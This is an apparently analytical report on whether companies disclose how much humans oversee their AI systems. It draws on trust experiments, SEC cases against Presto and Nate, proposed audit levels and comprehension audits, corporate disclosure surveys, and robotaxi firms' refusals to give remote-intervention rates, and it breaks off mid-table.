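Two experiments on investment advice varied whether a human supervised the AI, and they reached opposite results. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) invited customers at two branches of a German savings bank to invest in ten personal loans, with real payouts for some of them. Customers who learned that a banker had the final say over the AI's advice followed it 15.5 percentage points more often than those advised by the AI alone. The difference appeared only for riskier loans.

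The banker had not made the advice more accurate, since both versions were right on seven of the ten loans. Customers also followed the advice about as often when the researchers presented it as the banker's own work and did not mention AI. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker mainly provided emotional reassurance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison included only 87 customers and took place in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

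*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the same investment report labeled as the work of a human, of human-supervised AI, or of one of two kinds of unsupervised AI. Readers found the report least credible when it was labeled "human-supervised," but the differences were small, and the label had no effect on how people invested. A second experiment in the paper may explain the conflict. Credibility depended most on whether readers believed that someone competent had reviewed the work before they saw it. Customers in a bank branch could easily picture a competent banker, whereas the label "human-supervised" is vague.

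A firm with good oversight would then have a reason to publish details, such as who its reviewers are and how much they check, because merely claiming human oversight does little for it. But publishing a number would help only if it made readers believe that the review was competent, and neither experiment tested a disclosure with a number.

### The cost of admitting to AI

A firm that says people review 60 percent of its AI's decisions also tells customers that it uses AI and that nobody reviews the other 40 percent. In 2019 Luo and colleagues reported that a company's chatbots sold as well as skilled employees on sales calls when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 percent.

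The penalty has persisted in laboratory studies. In 2025, Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who trusted people less when those people disclosed that they had used AI. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

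Jabarian and Henkel found a much milder reaction to disclosure than the sales calls produced. Their AI interviewer identified itself at the start, and only 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. An applicant who hangs up loses the chance of a job, while someone who hangs up on an unwanted sales call loses nothing. The penalty for disclosing AI probably matters most where customers can easily go elsewhere, which is also where a firm would most want to avoid it.

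This penalty can stop unraveling even if every customer wants more human oversight, because customers may take silence to mean that no AI is involved. Suppose half the buyers in the four-firm example value a firm that mentions no AI at $100, while the other half correctly infer the average oversight of the silent firms. If the 60, 40 and 20 percent firms stay silent, the second group pays them $40, so a silent firm gets $70 on average. None of the three could get that much by publishing, so only the 80 percent firm publishes. If admitting to AI use also costs a firm more than $5 in lost trust, the 80 percent firm does better by staying silent too, since it would then get $75 on average.

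The risk of exposure gives firms a reason to disclose their AI use. If admitting it costs a firm $10 per customer and being exposed costs $25, the firm does better by hiding it only if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. These figures are invented, but Schilke and Reimann's results support the assumption that exposure does more damage than admission. If disclosure were compulsory, each firm would still lose some trust, but customers could no longer switch to a rival that only appeared to use no AI.

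Firms that use no AI can try to profit from the penalty with a "human-made" label. Yang and colleagues cite several studies, mostly of creative work, in which people valued a product less once they knew generative AI had helped make it. Buyers still might not pay extra for the label, since they may already assume that an unlabeled product is human-made. The label should become more valuable as AI products become common and buyers stop making that assumption. In finance, some firms already advertise human involvement without claiming to avoid AI. Vanguard, for example, offers automated investment advice with access to human advisers, while its competitor Wealthfront offers a fully automated service.

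### Customers who differ in what they want

Customers differ in how much they value human help in everyday services. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, more than 70 percent of consumers wanted human help with complex purchases or service problems, and only 19 percent would pay for AI shopping assistants. In another survey, by the company Decagon and reported by Customer Experience Dive, younger customers tended to prefer self-service and older ones human support. Companies that sell technology or advice about it have an interest in such findings, but academic work also found that customers differ. *To Partner with Human or Robot?*, a study of hotels and tourism, found that less adventurous consumers would pay more to deal with human employees in person, while more adventurous ones would pay more to deal with robots.

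It is harder to tell whether business buyers value human oversight, because the person who buys an AI system is often not the person being evaluated. An employer buys hiring software to get through applications quickly, whereas an applicant wants a person to decide. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in which more than 90 percent of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants. Although 88 percent of the executives agreed that qualified candidates were screened out because their résumés did not match the job description exactly, they kept the software. A vendor that published a high human-review rate would please applicants, who do not pay it, but might make employers worry about delays.

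The law can push such buyers toward human review even if they don't value it. European data protection law gives people a qualified right to refuse decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain recruitment systems, although the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. New York City's law instead requires a bias audit and a notice to candidates. The same vendor might give its European customers evidence of human review and its New York customers an audit report. Applicants would value the audit less, because an independent bias audit added only 6.8 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the effect of a human decision-maker.

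A public purchaser may have to follow the preferences of the people most likely to stop using a service. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI into breast screening against women's preferences could cut participation by up to 22 percent. A screening program fails if women stop coming, so its managers have reason to keep human readers for the 42 percent who strongly oppose AI, even though another 40 percent care mainly about accuracy. The managers can also write the number of human readers into a contract and check compliance.

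The table sorts these markets by whether customers agree.

| Market | How customers rank more human oversight | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring decisions and medical diagnosis | Mostly better than AI alone, with little reward for extra thoroughness | Imagined choices |
| Advice on risky investments | Probably better, if they can picture a competent reviewer | Real payouts, but conflicting results |
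| First-round job interviews, simple predictions and robotaxi rides | Often worse, when the human conducts the service | Real choices and prices |
| Breast screening, customer service and hotels | Split | Imagined choices and surveys |
| Software that employers buy to judge other people | Probably worse, unless the law requires it | Survey of executives |

Customers most clearly value human oversight when AI makes high-stakes decisions about people. Even then, the evidence that they prefer some oversight to none is much stronger than the evidence that they prefer 80 percent oversight to 60 percent. Firms in those markets therefore have a good reason to announce that a human is involved, but only a weak reason to publish how much that human does.

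## False claims and audits: whether an oversight level can be proved

Announcing that a human is involved helps a firm only if customers believe it. In the original unraveling models, customers can trust a firm's claims because either anyone can check them or liars expect punishment. Companies' claims about AI have not always been so trustworthy. In 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, acted against one company and the founder of another over statements about how little human labor their products needed. Both companies had people doing the work out of sight.

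### Drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a speech recognition product for taking drive-through orders. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent. Presto accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), without admitting or denying its findings.

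At restaurants that used Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A contract worker, usually in the Philippines or India, then typed every order into the system, and the software read back a confirmation. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70 percent of orders.

Presto's 95 percent claim relied on a narrow definition of intervention. The company counted one only when restaurant staff stepped in, so an order typed entirely by a worker abroad counted as untouched. Even by that definition, the average across restaurants using Presto's technology was 85 percent, as the company disclosed in December 2023. A figure for human oversight could mislead in the same way, since it depends on which people the firm counts.

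Presto's executives saw the problem, but outsiders mostly did not. One executive warned in January 2023 that investors were hearing of 95 percent accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". A stock analyst who covered Presto assumed the rates counted any human intervention, and learned otherwise only from a November 2023 filing.

That filing was a poor correction. In it, Presto said that people intervened in over 70 percent of orders, but four weeks later it explained that this was the rate only at the few restaurants testing the newer version. At the rest, people still entered every order. If one restaurant in ten had the newer version, the overall rate would have been about 97 percent. Presto made both disclosures only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

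The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again but did not fine it. Perera (2025) called this a non-monetary settlement in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*. The SEC took account of the company's finances, cooperation and corrections. It also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate.

### The investor who asked

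Nate, a New York startup, offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million for it, according to *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC's notice of the charges it brought that April. Most of the detail comes from the SEC's court complaint (2025). The SEC's claims are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case.

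In early 2020 an employee of an investment fund asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved", as disclosure theory expects a skeptical audience to do. He answered that the app succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and over 99 percent of the time on the sites its target customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

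The fund also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete the investors' orders promptly. The fund invested $4 million in April 2020 and another $5.4 million the next year, and has recovered none of the money.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger also hid the true rate from most of his staff by restricting access to a dashboard that displayed it and calling the data a "trade secret". If so, he was using proprietary cost as an excuse. The two criminal charges each carry a maximum of 20 years in prison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test*, describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward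 trial instead of a settlement. The court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026.

### What a liar can expect to lose

An investor can ask the right question and still get a false answer, so much depends on the punishment for lying. If the firm that reviews 20 percent of decisions in the four-firm example claims to review 80 percent, and buyers believe it, it gains $60 per customer. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, lying is profitable unless getting caught costs the firm more than $600 per customer.

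Official penalties on companies look small by that measure. Besides Presto, which paid nothing, Quinn Emanuel lists two investment advisers that paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 to settle SEC claims that they had advertised AI they did not have. Lost funding and private lawsuits probably deter more. Nate could not complete its next funding round after a news report cast doubt on its technology in June 2022, and it shut down in January 2023. Investors filed 16 private class actions over AI claims in 2025, compared with 7 in 2023.

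Presto and Nate hid their use of human workers because investors wanted automation. Customers who value oversight have more to fear from the opposite lie, in which a firm advertises human review that does not take place. Cases of overstated automation are a poor guide to how common that lie is, because it is harder to detect. Hidden workers leave invoices and, in Nate's case, hundreds of possible witnesses, but a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves the same log as one who reads it all. Investors also have money at stake and a regulator to complain to, whereas a patient whose scan nobody checked has little reason to suspect anything.

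The phrase "human in the loop" can make human involvement sound greater or smaller than it is. After the news report about Nate, Saniger allegedly said that the company used humans in the loop only for a few tasks, such as payment risk and completing purchases in "edge cases".

### Why a signature proves little

Nobody can rerun a human review the way a laboratory can test another bottle of salad dressing to check the fat content on the label. An auditor can judge whether the decision was right, but a right decision does not prove that the reviewer thought about it, because the AI may have been right without help.

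In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. They also offer evidence that formal review can continue while attention declines. They examined between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes a quarter in public projects run by 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Among changes with no trace of AI use, another person had formally reviewed about 80 percent in both early 2024 and mid-2026, but the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half. Among changes with traces of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 level.

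A firm that published only the share of changes reviewed would have appeared to keep up its oversight throughout. Comments per line may have fallen because there was more code to review. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers who wrote as many comments as before would have written about a third as many per line. Comments are a loose measure of attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to add, and public projects may differ from work inside a company. But Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

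The firm also chooses which decisions to count. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 10,000 claims a day, pays 8,000 immediately and recommends refusing 2,000, and people look at 1,800 of the refusals. The insurer can truthfully report that people review 90 percent of refusals or 18 percent of all claims. If a reviewer approves refusals in batches of 50 with one click, the insurer can count each click as 50 reviews. An auditor can confirm that the 90 percent is calculated correctly, but the choice of what to count may mislead customers more than any error in the calculation would.

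Some false claims are easy to disprove. If the insurer employs five reviewers for eight hours a day, they have at most 80 seconds for each of the 1,800 refusals, so they cannot be spending ten minutes on each. An auditor can check this with only the payroll and the number of refusals. But these records cannot show whether the reviewers spent that time reviewing.

### Four levels of audit

To go further, an auditor needs access inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI. The levels cover safety and security in general, but they also indicate how much access an auditor would need to check a claim about human oversight.

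| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the AI system, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
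| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

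Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026, they regarded AAL-1 as the best of current practice, expected AAL-2 to become feasible that year, and considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 audit would reveal little about human oversight, because the auditor would mostly have to accept the company's account of what its staff do. The Nate case shows the weakness of testing from outside, since the fund's test purchase succeeded. At AAL-2, auditors compare records such as release checklists with what staff describe in interviews, so they could discover that reviewers were skipping checks. They would probably have caught Presto, where the reliance on human workers was well known inside the company. They might still have missed the truth about Nate, because Saniger allegedly told his automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with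 other employees. Auditors could therefore have interviewed people in other departments who believed the claims.

### Asking staff to explain their work

AAL-2 auditors interview staff to learn how a company makes decisions in practice, but Bodkin and colleagues note that no existing scheme, including AAL-2, tests whether the people responsible understand the work. In October 2026 they proposed "comprehension audits" of AI laboratories to test this. Independent auditors would work inside the company for months and choose a piece of research to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would prepare without telling the people responsible for it, then call them at short notice to a meeting of about 90 minutes.

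The meeting resembles a thesis defense. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general cannot. The auditors consider whether staff understood the work when they did it, which is meant to make cramming useless. If the staff fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

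If staff do not understand one piece of work in ten, 22 random audits have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one such failure, because the chance that all 22 find nothing is 0.9²², or about 0.10. This assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognize them. Reaching the same 90 percent chance takes 9 audits if staff do not understand a quarter of the work, and 45 if they do not understand one piece in twenty.

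It takes more audits to prove that oversight is good than to raise an alarm. A company that passed 22 audits in a row could say, with 90 percent confidence, only that its failure rate was below about 10 percent. To claim a rate below 2 percent with the same confidence, it would need to pass 114.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time to train auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, so 114 audits would take about 5,200. At an assumed $300 an hour, the auditors' time would cost $300,000 for the pilot and nearly $1.6 million for the 114 audits. The method has no real-world record yet. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the test was too weak to detect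 gaps.

Comprehension audits suit research, where one piece of work may take weeks, but they make little sense for an insurer's 1,800 refusals a day. The planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend seem better suited to that kind of review. If an auditor slips 100 wrongly refused claims into the queue and reviewers catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between about 71 and 87 percent, and a second auditor could repeat the test. The result is reliable only if reviewers don't know which claims are planted and the errors resemble those the AI makes.

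### Certificates and promises of audits

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, and their certificates cover model development as well as products. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has management processes for AI and that an outsider has examined them, but not of how much work people review or whether they understand what they approve, because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the audit does not address what staff understand. Neither company has published its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted, so customers cannot check which ones concern human oversight.

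Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has called for the government to require this. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing human understanding, although evaluators with such access would be well placed to do it. The two companies' own figures on research automation do not measure human understanding either.

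Six companies made a broader promise on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) describes four layers of oversight that include internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards. On December 3, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalty for missing the date.

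The outside auditors' job is to "monitor model safety", a phrase Stan (2026) quotes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could do that, for instance by testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, without asking who approves the model's work inside the company. The standards for internal controls, which Stan reports are due in January, could still cover human oversight, since a rule that a person must approve certain actions is a control. Whether they do seems to be largely up to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

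Even an audit that covered human oversight would not start unraveling unless the results reached customers or investors. If the auditor reports only to the board, outsiders have nothing to compare. A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, much as senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment picked their most flattering evidence. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the company to pay.

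### Cost or measurement

For small vendors, cost is the larger obstacle. In the earlier example, a $150,000 audit kept a vendor with 2,000 customers below the disclosure threshold, and an AAL-1 audit would cost two to four times as much.

The leading AI companies can almost certainly afford audits. Six of them have already agreed to pay for outside auditors, and 1,000 hours is about six months' work for one person. Their harder problem is that nobody has settled what an auditor should measure. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand them, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify how well. American bank regulators, who have supervised the use of statistical models for years, left generative AI out of their revised 2026 guidance because it is changing so quickly.

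Human oversight can be measured to some extent. Auditors can use working hours to estimate the most attention reviewers could have given, plant errors to see how many they catch, and question them to test how much they understand. But each firm can choose which of these measures to use and what counts as a decision, and an honest auditor would confirm whichever figure it chose. A shared definition would probably help more than cheaper audits, at least for large companies, because customers could then compare firms' audited figures.

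## Surveys of what companies publish about human oversight

Most large companies have not published a policy on human oversight of AI, let alone figures that customers could compare. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies worldwide. Only 12.4 percent report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, while 40 percent report that their board or a committee oversees AI.

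Board oversight differs from human review of an AI's work. A board that discusses AI twice a year could count toward the 40 percent even if no director ever looks at an automated decision. The Foundation and UNESCO attribute the gap to such bodies being easier for companies to set up and describe than day-to-day controls. "AI oversight" in an annual report is therefore more likely to refer to directors than to people who review AI decisions.

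### What the 12.4 percent measures

The researchers collected public documents, such as annual reports, governance webpages and privacy policies, and had a large language model use them to fill in a questionnaire about each company. They instructed the model to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could review, correct and add to their entries.

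Errors by the model probably do not change the estimated share much. The true share would be 15.5 percent if the model missed one in five published policies, and a little under 10 percent if it wrongly found a policy at 3 percent of the companies that had published none.

The larger problem is that the other 87.6 percent includes both companies that say they have no policy and companies that say nothing. If unraveling worked, this would hardly matter, because posting a policy costs almost nothing. Every company that had one would post it, and silence would mean that there was none. But if half of the 87.6 percent have an unpublished policy, then 56 percent of all companies have a policy and fewer than a quarter of those have published it. A researcher could find out how many policies are unpublished by comparing companies' private answers to the questionnaire with their public documents.

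The Foundation and UNESCO treat missing information as "insufficient information" rather than assume that a practice is absent. This is reasonable for researchers, but unraveling requires customers to assume that undisclosed practices are absent.

Even a published policy does not reveal a company's level of oversight. All four firms in the earlier example could truthfully publish the same promise that a human oversees their AI, whether people review 80 percent of its decisions or 20 percent.

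Companies that publish one kind of information about AI tend to publish others. Of the 836 companies that report any assessment of their AI's impact, 28.7 percent also report a human-oversight policy. By subtraction, about 6 percent of the remaining companies do. Companies that assess their AI may supervise it more, or they may just have staff who write such documents. Size also seems to matter, as the fixed-cost model predicts. Among the largest companies, 16.4 percent report independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 percent of the smallest.

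### Fifty companies' formal reports

A review for the nonprofit Partnership on AI found human oversight mentioned more often, partly because it counted any mention of a topic and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* examined formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, many of them among the world's largest. Of these companies, 40 percent mentioned the need for human oversight. Saying that oversight is needed also commits a company to less than a policy does.

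Technology companies published more than the others on most topics. For example, 88 percent of them stated a commitment to responsible AI, compared with 40 percent of the others. But the same share of each group, 40 percent, addressed human oversight. One possible reason is that companies selling AI gain less from drawing attention to the people behind it than hospital groups or banks do, since those have patients or borrowers to reassure.

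In AI reports and policies, 32 percent of companies mentioned the need for human oversight, but only 10 percent did so in reports for investors. Companies discussed privacy almost as often in investor reports (36 percent) as in AI reports (40 percent), so the gap for oversight can't be only because an AI report is the natural place to discuss it. The gap fits the earlier suggestion that investors may see human review as a labor cost.

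Allison-Hope and colleagues found hardly any numbers in what companies wrote about AI's effects on people. Unraveling can't begin until a firm with a good figure publishes it, and these reports contain no such figure. Elsewhere, robotaxi companies have withheld how often remote staff step in, while some AI laboratories have published figures on how far they have automated their research.

### Thirty AI agents

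AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, have more detailed documentation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They used public sources, including product demonstrations, and invited the developers to correct the results. They rated each agent's autonomy from 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to 5, where the user only watches.

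| Kind of agent | Number in the index | Usual autonomy level | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44 percent |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60 percent |
| Business workflow agents, once running | 13 | 3 to 5 | 66 percent |

The chat assistants leave users the most control, and their developers also publish the most about safety. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, but this looks like the start of unraveling, with the best-placed firms disclosing and the others staying quiet. However, the developers of the more autonomous agents do not hide how little supervision their products need. Users of Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, for example, have no easy way to step in until the task is finished. Customers who want to hand over a chore may see that as an advantage.

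Developers mainly leave out evidence about safety, such as test results. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries (56 percent), compared with about 8 percent of all other entries. Grossman's distinction between oranges and doctors helps explain this. Anyone with an account can see whether an agent asks permission before making a payment, so a developer gains nothing by withholding that information. But only the developer knows how the agent performed in internal tests.

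The index covers whether people can stop the system, which is one part of the level of human oversight. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run on their own with no documented way to stop them.

Even when a company documents a control, readers learn little about how much oversight users exercise. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically and run in the background without approval. Defaults also change, as they did in August 2026 for Claude Code, another agent in the index.

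### A falling transparency score

Disclosure by AI developers also declined in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models out of 100 for openness about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The index measures general openness, so it shows only whether developers are becoming more willing to disclose information, not what they reveal about human oversight.

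Part of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the 100 indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the new companies can't explain why older ones lost points, including 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for the French company Mistral. Some developers also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores. Audiences should be as wary of these omissions as of the health plans that stopped publishing their quality scores.

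The rise in 2024 came after the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which suggests that some of it was unpublished in 2023 only because nobody had asked for it.

### New York's layoff form

Since March 2025, New York State's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* describes a second screen where employers that tick the box specify AI or another technology. The question is about replacing workers, not supervising AI, but it similarly asks a company to disclose its reliance on machines.

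No employer has ticked the box for AI-driven layoffs. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gave the same count and result. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported no such notice on December 3 but gave no newer count of filings.

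Employers may be hiding automation, they may honestly doubt that it caused the layoffs, or it may have displaced few workers. The last possibility could explain a result of zero only if automation contributed to very few of these layoffs. If it contributed to 1 percent of them and every employer answered accurately, there would be a 20 percent chance that none of 160 filers ticked the box. At 2 percent, the chance falls to about 4 percent, and at 5 percent to about 0.03 percent.

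Public announcements suggest a higher rate than the filings do. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 160 filings because it counts jobs, covers the whole country and is mostly for a later period. The count for the same months of 2025, which overlap with the filings, was 54,694.

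The announcements may also exaggerate. Blaming AI for job cuts can make a company look efficient to investors, the same audience to whom Presto and Nate overstated their automation. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming these layoffs strictly on AI, because there is still little evidence that it makes workplaces more productive. He also cites Goldman Sachs research that found the effects on jobs limited to a narrow set of industries. Employers could therefore be reporting AI's role accurately to the state while overstating it in public.

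The evidence that companies conceal AI's role in layoffs is weak. HR Grapevine notes that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have all discussed adopting AI tools, but a company can adopt AI and lay people off for other reasons. Better evidence would be a company that publicly attributed specific job cuts in New York to AI but left the automation box empty on the state layoff notice for those cuts.

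According to National Law Review, the state added the question to the form without amending the layoff law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause. An employer that installed an AI system in the same year that it lost a large contract may not know how many layoffs each caused. Ticking the box has no obvious benefit, so an unsure employer will probably leave it empty. If most employers reason this way, automation could have contributed to a fair number of the layoffs without anyone lying. This uncertainty is probably the main reason for the empty boxes, though some concealment is likely too.

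Unraveling theory would not predict useful answers from this form, because an employer can leave the box empty at little risk even if automation contributed. An empty box also looks the same whether the employer considered the question or skipped it. Separate boxes for "yes", "no" and "don't know" would at least show when an employer had declined to answer.

New York's legislature has since passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state each year on how they use AI. They would have to describe any human oversight measures and would face penalties of up to $500 a day for not reporting, according to National Law Review. The first reports would be due in March 2027, but the governor had not signed the bill when the New York State Senate published *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing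 of AI Labor Information Act* on August 27, 2026. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the bill, calling the report "intensive".

The state would publish the results only by industry, region and company size, so customers could not use them to compare vendors. The bill could still encourage voluntary disclosure. A company that has reported to the state can't plausibly tell a customer that it has never examined its oversight, and one with a good report could show it to customers at almost no extra cost.

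### Whether silence costs companies anything

Companies say little about human oversight in investor reports, but most warn of legal and security risks from AI. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 82 percent warned that they might break laws on technology, and 78 percent warned of security breaches or system failures. They suggest that companies disclose these risks to protect themselves, since investors can sue over an omission. Only 36 percent warned that they might fall short of society's expectations for responsible AI. The threat of punishment seems to make companies disclose some risks, but the information is not always useful, since many companies named a risk without saying how likely or serious it was.

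Customers may also apply some pressure. The three highest scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Wan and colleagues infer that the large developers in the middle want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If the market were unraveling, they would keep disclosing to avoid being grouped with the developers below them.

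The AI Agent Index offers less evidence that silence hurts companies. When Staufer and colleagues invited corrections, only 23 percent of the companies replied at all, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The companies' products had become prominent despite the gaps in what they published. But the index would not include an agent that failed because cautious buyers avoided it, so it can't rule out that silence hurts some sellers.

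None of these sources links disclosure to sales or prices, so none can show whether customers pay less to a company that says nothing about human oversight. The studies of salad dressing and restaurant grades could measure what buyers did because a law had made the information public on a known date. California could provide a similar date for automation, since employers there must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff from July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes, however, that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged.

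## Case report: robotaxi companies and their remote operators

In February 2026 a United States senator asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles, mostly robotaxis, how often their remote assistance staff advise a vehicle. These staff work in an office and help when a vehicle is stuck or its software is uncertain. Because all seven companies were asked the same question, this is a cleaner test of unraveling than a survey of whatever companies choose to publish. If a low intervention rate is good news, at least the company with the lowest rate should have answered, but none of the seven gave a figure.

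### One question out of fourteen

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions on February 3, 2026 to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless truck company Aurora. In the letter to Waymo, Markey (2026) asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and the share in which a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. The companies replied between February 17 and March 26, and Markey's staff then sent follow-up questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published on March 31, reports that every company refused to disclose how often remote sessions occurred.

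Five of them gave reasons. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies", and Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, called the company's operational details proprietary and offered a private briefing. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly and that the numbers could mislead without a standard measure. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla skipped the question and wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

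Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, gave the longest explanation. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in the company's reply that Waymo tracks requests for help by city and time of day, and that requests per mile have fallen materially. He called the raw number of requests "not material" to judging the system, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. He also wrote that the figures would show competitors Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans.

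| Company | Reason for withholding the intervention rate | Where remote staff work | One-way delay between vehicle and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Proprietary details | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
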